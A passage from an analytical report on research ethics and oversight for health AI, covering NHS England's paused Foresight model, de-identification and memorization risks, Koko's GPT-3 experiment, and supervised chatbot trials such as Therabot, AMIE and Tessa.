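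The arrangement was deliberate. *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that the agreement let the universities approve individual projects and that the national advisory groups did not review them. It lists 71 projects. Foresight was number CCU078, and its full title described a model "of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

medConfidential, a group that campaigns on health privacy, accuses Health Data Research UK of having "set and mark its own homework". medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) is its complaint to the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection. But the charity did not decide alone. A second ministerial answer, Merron (2025), in *NHS*, explains that NHS Digital, and later NHS England, had a representative on the Approvals and Oversight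 Board and that no project could proceed without that person's approval. Members of the public took part in approving projects as well. If the approval was a mistake, NHS England shared in it.

The legal basis is less clear. During the pandemic, government notices let health bodies share confidential records for Covid-19 work without the usual permissions. medConfidential argues that Foresight began after those exceptions had wound down, while DESIblitz, a news site, reports that emergency data laws still applied to it. They may be referring to different legal instruments, since the order to collect the GP data could outlast the notices. On either account, the data came on the condition that researchers use it for Covid-19.

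### The doctors' objection

The researchers announced Foresight on May 7, 2025, with quotations from two cabinet ministers. In minutes for May 15, NHS England (2025) recorded that its Advisory Group for Data had heard about the model and that such a use of the data was "novel". Staff were then working out, late in the process, what data the project had used and what governance applied to it.

The Joint GP IT Committee, run by the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners, wrote to NHS England that month to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee had not known that researchers were training an AI model on the GP records gathered for work on Covid-19. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information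 Commissioner.

NHS England paused the project on May 29, and the news came out in early June. In Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), David Wrigley of the BMA said that patients should not have to worry about their words being "fed to AI models without the full range of safeguards". Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP, made a narrower point in a statement from the college (2025). GPs are data controllers, legally responsible for how their patients' data is used, and Hawthorne wanted to be sure that nobody was using it "beyond its scope".

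NHS England's defense was mostly about security, citing the approved researchers, the closed environment and the checks on results. It also said that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The group had done so, but the agreement did not mention Foresight, so the committee's statement that it had not known is also true.

A spokesperson went further in a statement that DESIblitz quotes, arguing that data protection law did not apply because the training data was anonymized and so was not personal data. The project left out people who had told their GP not to share their records, but other opt-outs, including the national one, made no difference because they do not cover data that the NHS considers de-identified. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee asked for confirmation that data protection principles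 were being upheld, though there would have been little to confirm if the law did not apply at all. NHS England told Pulse that its data protection officer would review the project after this request.

### The pause and its aftermath

The most useful evidence on whether the approval process worked comes from other projects under the same agreement as Foresight. According to NHS England's June 5 minutes, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), it had stopped new projects under the agreement, but eight were already under review. It sent all eight to the advisory group, which met on June 12.

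The group supported four of the eight projects and did not support the others, mainly because Covid-19 was not central enough to them. medConfidential's complaint says that a majority failed, but the correct figure is half. One of the unsupported projects was a study of hospital and ambulance use in the last year of life, which most members judged too broad. The NHS England minutes also record that the group asked whether any of the projects would use AI and advised the universities to make sure they knew what any models would be used for after a project ended.

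Nobody put Foresight through the same test in public. It would have had trouble passing, since a model that predicts any of 40,000 kinds of event is about much more than Covid-19. In their announcement, the researchers accepted that the model was restricted to Covid-related research, though they were exploring how to widen its use. Better drafting might still have got it through. In October the group reviewed revised versions of two of the rejected projects, including the one on the last year of life, and NHS England recorded its agreement that Covid-19 was now sufficiently central.

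NHS England does not appear to have published the result of its data protection officer's review. Its page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as paused, and there is no sign that work has resumed since. The view of the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is also hard to find. When someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld part of the material, according to its log of the request, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

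### How American hospitals train on records

American developers have trained models on more data than Foresight used, with much less controversy. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on Cosmos, a database of patient records from hospitals that use Epic's software. They were trained with the same method as Foresight, on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. The largest had a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On most of 78 prediction tasks, the models matched or beat others built specifically for the task.

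The paper describes the Cosmos records as de-identified, which normally puts such research outside both the Common Rule and HIPAA.

A project at NYU Langone had more review. For *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained a model called NYUTron on 7.25 million clinical notes from 387,144 patients. They used the text largely as doctors had written it, without first removing names. According to the ethics statement, NYU Langone's review board approved the research, and the methods followed the board's guidelines. The board presumably waived consent, since asking several hundred thousand past patients would have been impractical. The team then ran the model on 29,286 discharges as they happened, to predict which patients would be back within a month. It identified 82 percent of those who returned, but only about one in five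 of its warnings was correct.

An earlier Google paper reported review board decisions loosely. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 216,221 adults at two university hospitals, in San Francisco and Chicago. Its ethics statement reports approval "with waiver of informed consent or exemption at each institution". Only a waiver requires a board to make findings about risk, and a reader can't tell which hospital granted one.

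None of these routes includes a check on whether a study fits the purpose promised for the records, which is the question that stopped Foresight. The American hospitals had collected their records for care and billing and, unlike England, had not promised to use them for only one kind of research. Once the identifiers are removed or a board has waived consent, a model that predicts heart attacks is as acceptable as a study of Covid-19.

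### Whether removing the name removes the person

Both systems rely heavily on de-identification. The British Heart Foundation said in its version of the announcement that "personal information has been stripped away" from Foresight's data. medConfidential explains that, in practice, NHS England replaces the name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a pseudonym and leaves everything else unchanged, including dates. All of a person's events stay linked, which is necessary for a model to learn from them.

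medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find her record and read the rest. Few women have three children within the five years that Foresight's data covers, but other dated events would do as well. A colleague might know when somebody broke a wrist, had an operation and went on maternity leave.

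Tests on real hospital data support this. In *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), Yoo, Thaler and colleagues used newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses in Maine and Vermont to look for patients in hospital datasets without names. They found a unique match for 69 of 244 people in Maine (28 percent) and 16 of 47 in Vermont (34 percent). When they reduced the detail to meet HIPAA's standard for de-identified data, the matches fell to 8 people in Maine (3 percent) and 5 in Vermont (11 percent). So de-identification that meets the legal standard protects most people but not all. The samples are small, and people who have been in the news are easier to find than most. A unique match can also be the wrong person.

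Written notes are harder to de-identify because they contain so much incidental detail. In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, the NYUTron paper's lead author, and colleagues trained a language model on NYU notes with the identifiers removed. They used it to infer facts such as the patient's sex and neighborhood, which together narrow down who the patient could be. Diagnoses alone carried some information about where a patient lived. The method singled out only a small share of individuals, but a note that meets HIPAA's standard can still contain clues that no list of identifiers covers.

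Training creates a separate risk that the model will memorize individual patients' records. A model can lower its prediction error by learning that chest pain often leads to admission, which is what its builders want, or by memorizing one patient's sequence of events. To test for memorization, researchers give a model the start of a record from its training data and check whether its continuation matches the real one more closely than general medical knowledge could explain. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1 percent of its training text. Larger models memorized more, passages repeated many times in the training data were more likely to be memorized, and longer prompts extracted more memorized text.

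The results for health records are mixed:

- Lehman, Jain and colleagues put invented names into real hospital notes and trained a small language model on them. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), they report that simple attacks could not usefully connect the names to the patients' conditions. But that model was built to fill in blanks, and models that write at length are easier to draw text from.
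- *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found more memorization in models adapted to medicine than earlier work had found in general ones. The tests included models tuned on about 13,000 hospital records from Yale. Up to 87 percent of what a model had memorized in an earlier stage of training survived later tuning on new tasks.
- Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested a publicly available model trained on coded records, the kind of data Foresight uses. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, they found that it gave away more about a patient the more of that patient's record the tester already had.

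The last result is fairly reassuring for the typical patient, because an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen blood tests to extract one more fact already has most of the record. It is less reassuring for someone with a rare disease, since a few codes may be enough to identify them. The result also comes from a single model, so it can't be assumed to hold for one trained on the records of 57 million people.

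Foresight's builders could run these tests themselves. medConfidential complained that they had not assessed how they would show that the model contained no personal data, and New Scientist reported in May 2025 that the team had not yet tested for memorization but was looking into it. The secure environment makes this less urgent, because while the model stays there, an attacker would have to be an approved researcher or get past the people who check the results. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, called privacy in such models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and urged that they remain under strict NHS control. But a model that can never leave the secure environment is of limited use to a hospital, so the builders would have to run the tests before any use in care.

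On this evidence, "de-identified" describes how the data was processed, and how safe the data is depends on who can access it and what they already know. The American definition of a human subject partly allows for this, because it depends on whether an investigator could "readily" identify a person. That becomes easier as tools improve, so a board that accepted a dataset as de-identified in 2018 might reasonably decide otherwise now.

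### Privacy and purpose

The GPs complained that they had handed over records for one purpose and learned from an announcement that researchers had used them for what looked like another. Better encryption or a memorization test would not resolve this complaint, because it would still apply if nobody could identify a patient from Foresight.

The complaints about privacy and purpose are easy to confuse because both sides talk about "patient data concerns", and NHS England answered the complaint about purpose largely with evidence about privacy. A technical safeguard can fix a privacy problem after the fact, but a new use of the records needs agreement from somebody with the authority to give it, preferably before the use starts. Once a model has been trained, the options are poor because the reliable way to remove one set of records is to retrain the model without them.

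The second complaint is hard to pursue under American law. In 2019 Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued the University of Chicago and Google over their use of patient records in research. The hospital had removed names but left in treatment dates and doctors' notes. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because Dinerstein had not shown a concrete injury, and nobody was accused of identifying any patient. If harm means being identified, a patient who objects only to the use of their records has no grounds to sue.

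People can still feel wronged by how their data or samples are used. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be a study of diabetes, which was common among them. Researchers at Arizona State University later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. The tribe objected to what the researchers had studied, and removing the names would not have resolved that objection.

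Foresight is a milder case, and there is a good argument for it. It was meant to improve care, no company got the data, and the patients lost nothing they would notice. Predicting illness after the pandemic is at least related to Covid-19. A national model also needs nearly everyone's records to work for minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets tend to miss, and getting signed consent from 57 million people was never realistic.

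NHS England could have taken the project to the GPs' advisory group, as it had done with the agreement itself, without asking each patient. This would have taken little effort, since the Advisory Group for Data got through eight projects under one agenda item. NHS England also had a practical reason to do it, because large numbers of patients opting out make the data worse for every later study. In 2021, when the government planned a new collection of GP records for research and planning, more than a million people opted out of sharing their data in about a month, the Observer reported, and the plan stalled.

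Researchers can use a model like Foresight to answer questions that nobody had in mind when they approved it, whereas a conventional study of Covid-19 and heart attacks ends in a table of results. Limits on what researchers may do with the data therefore do little unless they also cover the model. NHS England's case study lists uses beyond Covid-19 among the team's next aims. A review board or advisory group that approves such a project needs to decide at the start who may later approve a new use.

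The government has since begun to change what the GP data can be used for. In November 2025, according to a Digital Health report that MediFormatica reposted, it was planning to open the pandemic collection to research on other subjects, despite doctors' concerns, through a formal direction called "GP Data for Consented Research". medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025) reports in an update that the health secretary issued the direction in February 2026. As its title suggests, the direction is meant for studies such as UK Biobank, whose half a million volunteers agreed to researchers using their health records. The 57 million people in Foresight's training data did not agree to this, so the direction would not obviously cover the model.

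## Koko and health chatbots run by companies

Clinics, hospitals and a national health service ran the projects described so far, and all had a committee they could consult, even when they didn't. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public may have no such committee and, in the United States, usually has no legal duty to find one. The best-known example is Koko, a free service on which people in distress exchange short messages of support.

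### What Koko tested

Rob Morris and two partners started Koko in 2015 and raised venture capital for it, according to MIT Media Lab's *He sold his mental health startup to Airbnb*. Koko later became a nonprofit. A user describes a problem to a bot, which passes it anonymously to another user, who writes back. On the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you".

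For a few days in October 2022, Koko let helpers ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject, as Morris explained in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. (The headline names the wrong model, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.) On January 6, 2023, Morris announced on Twitter that GPT-3 had helped write about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. He said that users had rated these messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. But Koko had withdrawn the feature, he said, because it stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped.

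Many readers took this to mean that the recipients had not known. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had not told people first, and Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* found no sign of an up-front alert.

Morris soon gave a different account. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he said that the messages carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot" from the start, and that recipients could choose whether to read them. He told Gizmodo that the "people" who were put off were himself and his team. His Koko post, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), also states that recipients always saw that the bot had helped.

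The later account is specific and probably right about the label, though nobody outside Koko appears to have confirmed it. But people may not have learned much from the label, because Koko Bot was already the name of the assistant that greeted users and carried their messages. A teenager could easily have read it without realizing that a language model had written the whole reply.

If the labels were there all along, the most quoted finding in the announcement is also unsupported, since the people who gave the high ratings could see the label. Koko had better evidence from an earlier experiment with 1,284 users. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) found that people liked the same response less when it was presented as coming from a machine. The GPT-3 test produced a series of tweets, which outsiders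 can't use to check the ratings.

Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, accused Koko of deceiving potentially vulnerable people. That charge is much weaker if the messages were labeled. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI made a harmful suggestion, and labeling the messages wouldn't settle that question. Unlike a doctor who edits an AI-drafted portal message, Koko's helpers were anonymous and untrained, and some were in distress themselves, because Koko asks people who seek help to give it too.

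Morris replied that he had meant to temper enthusiasm for replacing therapists with GPT-3. He conceded to Gizmodo that it was "an important question" whether such work should go to a review board, and Koko announced that its clinical advisers would discuss it.

### The claim that the test was exempt

Morris also argued that the test did not need informed consent. He told Vice that users consent when they join, that Koko collected no identifying information, and that a university study of this kind would fall under an "exempt" category. Vice and Edwards both report that he cited having no plan to publish.

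The Common Rule almost certainly did not apply to Koko, since there is no sign that a federal agency paid for or ran the test. Edwards corrected an early version of his article that suggested otherwise. So Koko broke no federal research rule by skipping board review. The test was not exempt, however, because only research that the rule covers can be exempt from it.

Morris's comparison with a university study is mostly wrong too. Having no plan to publish is not an exemption; at most it suggests that a project isn't research, and Morris did announce the results, with a p-value, to help others think about the technology. People can also be human subjects even if the researchers never learn their names, so anonymity alone doesn't remove the need for review.

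The closest exemption, for benign behavioral interventions, covers only adults who agree in advance, so it would have excluded much of Koko's audience. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reports, citing Koko's website, that the service had more than 2 million users, most of them adolescents. A university could perhaps have exempted a version limited to adults who agreed to take part, if it accepted that a machine-written reply to a person in distress was harmless.

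Researchers would usually not decide for themselves whether a study is exempt. Brown University's *Exemption Categories*, for example, makes the university's research protection office responsible for every such decision. Exempt studies also still have to meet some obligations. MIT's *Investigator Responsibilities for Exempt Research* (2025) lists training and informed consent among its requirements, and the university can audit the work. Morris decided himself that his test was exempt and defended that decision only after the test was over.

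### When a university joins in

Morris told Vice that more complex Koko research had been exempt in the past. In two earlier collaborations with universities, neither review board exempted the experiment itself.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) describes an experiment on all 39,450 people who joined Koko over six weeks in 2017. Koko's server gave each new account a random string of characters and converted it to a number. People with even numbers went into the control group, and people with odd numbers went into the treatment group. Koko mainly used this assignment tool to compare features such as color schemes.

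Software and moderators flagged 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked the treatment group how likely they were to use the services and tried to reassure those who were reluctant, for instance by explaining that hotlines very rarely send the police. At follow-up, 49 percent of the treatment group reported using a service, compared with 40 percent of the control group. But nearly six in ten people did not answer the follow-up, and those at high risk may have been slightly less likely to answer.

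The article presents the random assignment as part of Koko's "ongoing quality improvement efforts", and Harvard's review board approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data". The data did exist before the analysis, but the article also calls the project a formal test and describes decisions the team made in advance, so the data came from a planned test. Users had agreed only to Koko's terms and conditions, which allowed it to share their posts for research.

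*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on young people at risk of harming themselves. In August and September 2022, Koko searched platforms such as Discord and Tumblr for users aged 18 to 25 whose posts contained words linked to self-harm, and directed them to its bot. It randomly assigned those who seemed to be in crisis to receive either a hotline number or a one-minute scripted exercise that ended with a safety plan and hotline details. Neither version used a language model. Among the 374 participants, those given the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later and were more than twice as likely to report using the resources.

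In 2023, journalists publicized a statement in the preprint that the study was not human subjects research. Stony Brook University's IRB office had determined this because the university's staff only analyzed de-identified data. Jessica Schleider, the Stony Brook psychologist on the team, told a reporter that Koko had designed the study and collected the data. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the experiment "inexcusable". That seems too harsh on the experiment itself, since both groups got hotline details, but a ten-minute follow-up could not show whether anyone was harmed later.

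Morris defended the experiment by arguing that a consent form would have driven away people who needed help. Boards weigh serious arguments like this whenever they consider a waiver of consent. A board might have accepted it or asked for a longer follow-up, but no board with authority over the whole experiment considered it.

Stony Brook probably applied the rules correctly, because a university's duties depend on what its own staff do. Cornell reached a similar decision about a 2012 experiment in which Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts shown to 689,003 people for a week. Facebook had run the experiment, and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. A university's board therefore oversees the whole study only if the university's staff recruit people, deal with them directly or receive identifiable data. If the company does all of that, the board has only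 the data analysis to consider, which is the part least likely to hurt anyone.

### Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users

Koko's experiment on 4,000 people was small by current standards. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million regular users, that one in four asks about health in a given week, and that more than 40 million ask every day. If OpenAI tested a new version on 1 percent of the users who ask about health in a given week, the test would include about 2 million people.

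OpenAI estimated in fall 2025 that in any given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

Smaller companies also run health chatbots. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* counted about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's store. It also cites a poll in which nearly 60 percent of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a human professional, so no clinician checked the answers they received.

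OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in early 2026. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* summarizes an outside test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who gave the chatbot written descriptions of cases. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It also failed to offer crisis resources consistently in a case of a patient contemplating suicide. OpenAI may have improved the chatbot since. The test put no patients at risk, but it could not show how often real users get such advice or what they do next.

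The company is in a much better position to find out. A company might want to know, for example, whether a blunter warning would send more people with chest pain to the hospital. It could show the blunter wording to a random half of the users who mention chest pain, then compare what the two groups type afterwards. But if the new wording frightens some people into closing the app, they may be the ones it harms, and the company may never hear from them again.

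### The rules that reach a company's tests

Consumer protection law mostly concerns what a company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a business that promised "real people" and secretly supplied a machine would risk FTC action. Koko might have been protected, however, because the FTC has limited power over genuine nonprofits. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It can demand such information, but it does not approve experiments in advance.

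Medical device law comes closest to requiring a review board, because the FDA's rules on clinical investigations apply regardless of who funds the research. But whether a chatbot is a device depends largely on the purpose its maker states, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, though people can still ask it whether to go to the emergency room. The exemption for some clinical decision support software does not apply to chatbots for patients, because it covers only software for health professionals. OpenAI has asked the FDA for a clearer route to approval for consumer AI devices, arguing that evidence for every possible disease would be neither feasible nor necessary.

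A few states regulate research that federal rules don't cover. Maryland requires anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds the work. Two law professors argued in 2014 that the law covered Facebook's experiment, but the state never sued over it. New York, where Koko had its office during the 2017 trial, requires written consent and committee review for some privately funded research. However, its definition refers to an intervention on the subject's body, and a text message probably isn't one. Newer chatbot laws regulate the product rather than the research. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, whether or not those users are part of a test.

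Medical journals generally require authors to report an ethics committee's decision and to register a clinical trial before it starts. These rules affect only companies that want to publish in those journals. The journal that published the Facebook paper later added a note of concern about consent but did not retract the paper. A company can avoid even that scrutiny by not publishing its results. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, complained to Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health often go unpublished, which leaves other companies free to repeat them.

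### Testing on volunteers

University researchers have shown that a chatbot can be tested on people who know they are in a study. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through a website for paid research volunteers. An ethics committee at Oxford approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. Data collection took less than eight weeks in 2024, and participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

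Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

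When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 percent of the time. They chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

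The conversations help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information. The models' responses still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

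Tests without human participants would have missed much of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its scores on particular scenarios did not predict those of real people. Scores on medical exam questions also predicted real people's results poorly.

The three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also not ill. A person with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it, or might panic and describe it worse. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed at these.

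More realistic tests need people with real symptoms, and companies such as OpenAI already have such users. A company could recruit consenting volunteers from among them and pay one of the independent boards that review drug trials to review its plan before the test begins. For most such tests, though, federal law doesn't require companies to take these steps.

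## Therabot, Tessa and what happens after a board approves

Universities and hospitals have also tested chatbots on patients, with a review board's approval and under close supervision. Dartmouth did this with Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and a Boston hospital did it with AMIE, a Google system that questions patients before they see a doctor. University researchers had earlier tested Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, in an approved trial. Tessa began giving diet tips only after that trial, when no board was responsible for it.

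### Therabot's trial

Nicholas Jacobson's lab at Dartmouth has been developing Therabot since 2019. The team trained the chatbot on sample therapy conversations that research assistants wrote using cognitive behavioral therapy and other established techniques. Dartmouth College paid for the trial, but American universities generally send research on people to their review boards regardless of who funds it.

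*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults recruited across the country through ads on Meta's platforms. They had depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

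The results appeared in NEJM AI in March 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51 percent in symptoms of depression, 31 percent in anxiety, and 19 percent in concerns about weight and body image. These figures measure how much Therabot's users changed from the start of the trial. People on a waiting list often improve somewhat too, so the chatbot's own effect is probably smaller, but all three groups of users improved significantly more than the people who waited.

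Jacobson compares the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist. Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial also can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of finally getting some attention. Dartmouth describes the participants as diagnosed, but the trial's registration, copied in Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, bases eligibility on three questionnaires.

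The registration excludes people in treatment for active suicidality and people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis. If a user wrote about suicide, the app displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. Staff monitored the chatbot's replies throughout. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times.

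Users sent about 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That rate is low, but it amounts to one correction for every eight users. Michael Heinz, who led the study with Jacobson, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

A board can require every one of these safeguards, because it can withhold approval until they are in the plan. It can also ask for specifics, such as how soon somebody will read a message sent at 3 a.m., since Therabot's use sometimes rose in the middle of the night. It is also fair to ask who was looking after the people on the waiting list, who had symptoms too but only filled out questionnaires every four weeks.

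Many chatbot studies have had less supervision. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such studies, found only two that reported formal monitoring for adverse events and none that defined the term.

The level of board review does not determine how closely a study is supervised. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* describes a study that George Washington University's board classed as exempt. Participants still gave written consent, and staff read the conversations two or three times a week. That is probably often enough for people trying to quit smoking, but not for someone who writes about suicide, because the message could go unread for days.

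### AMIE and the physician on the video call

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. It asked about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Google's parent company paid for the study.

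The hospital's board approved the protocol, and every patient signed a consent form. A physician watched each conversation live over a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if anyone was in immediate danger, if the exchange distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician went over any errors with the patient. The team stopped recruiting after ten patients to check that the supervision was working. The study's own staff made that check, whereas the later Nairobi trial had an independent data and safety monitoring board.

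No physician had to stop a conversation. Physicians added something on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Reviewers who read the patients' charts eight weeks later found the final diagnosis on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and at the top of it for 55. Doctors, who had more information, wrote more practical and cheaper treatment plans. In 16 of 60 surveys, though, they said they had no chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript before the visit.

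Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3 percent. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, so the study could not show whether AMIE would send a patient with a heart attack to the hospital.

The researchers excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. They excluded pregnant patients because of "institutional IRB constraints", the only exclusion they attribute to the board. That's an odd priority. Boards are used to excluding pregnant women from drug trials because the drug might harm the fetus, but a text chat can't do that directly. The danger is that AMIE would miss a pregnancy complication, and a physician was already watching for such mistakes.

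AMIE had become slow after 50 conversations, so halfway through the study the team replaced the model patients were talking to, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality. Their account of the switch doesn't mention the board, so it's unclear whether the board approved it.

Brodeur and colleagues also write that they made no changes to the protocol after the ten-patient pause. Yet they changed the model and, because recruitment was slow, raised the payment to patients from $25 to $50. Perhaps they mean only that the pause led to no changes. Changing the model also weakens the safety result a little, since each model had only about 50 conversations, and zero stops in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent.

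### Tessa after its trial

Tessa could send only replies that its designers had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, designed it with colleagues at several universities, and the company Cass operated it. The designers deliberately avoided generative AI. Futurism quotes her as saying that "we can't yet trust AI to offer sound mental-health advice".

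*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* reports that their trial had more than 700 volunteers and found that Tessa seemed to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term. It describes the volunteers as people with eating disorders, which can't be right for all of them if the researchers were counting new cases.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, then offered Tessa to the public. In March 2023, helpline volunteers learned that NEDA would phase out the helpline. One asked Tessa questions that callers often raised and got "completely unrelated" links, KFF Health News reported. NEDA denied that it had meant Tessa to replace the helpline, but people who would have called were now likely to use Tessa instead.

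In May an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published the advice Tessa had given her. It included eating 1,000 fewer calories a day and measuring body fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. Either habit could make an eating disorder worse. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

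Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that a systems upgrade in 2022 had given Tessa a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. According to Michigan Public (2023), NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had added it without NEDA's knowledge or approval. If the upgrade was in 2022, Tessa had been able to write its own replies for at least five months before NEDA found out.

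The original researchers do not seem to have known either. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft could only guess that there had been "some kind of error or bug" or that someone had turned on a feature like ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.

No review board had a say because the trial had ended and there was no research left to oversee. NEDA was providing a service, and Cass was maintaining its product. If Cass had wanted to add the feature during the trial, the researchers would have needed the board's approval first. In 2022 Cass answered only to NEDA, and NEDA says Cass never asked it about the change.

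The makers of Woebot, a chatbot for mood and anxiety, handled a similar change differently. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a randomized trial that compared the existing Woebot with a version that used generative AI. An independent board approved the trial on June 22, 2023, about three weeks after NEDA withdrew Tessa, and all participants consented. The company treated Woebot as an investigational medical device, so people could use the generative version only in a trial that a board had approved.

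### What an approval covers

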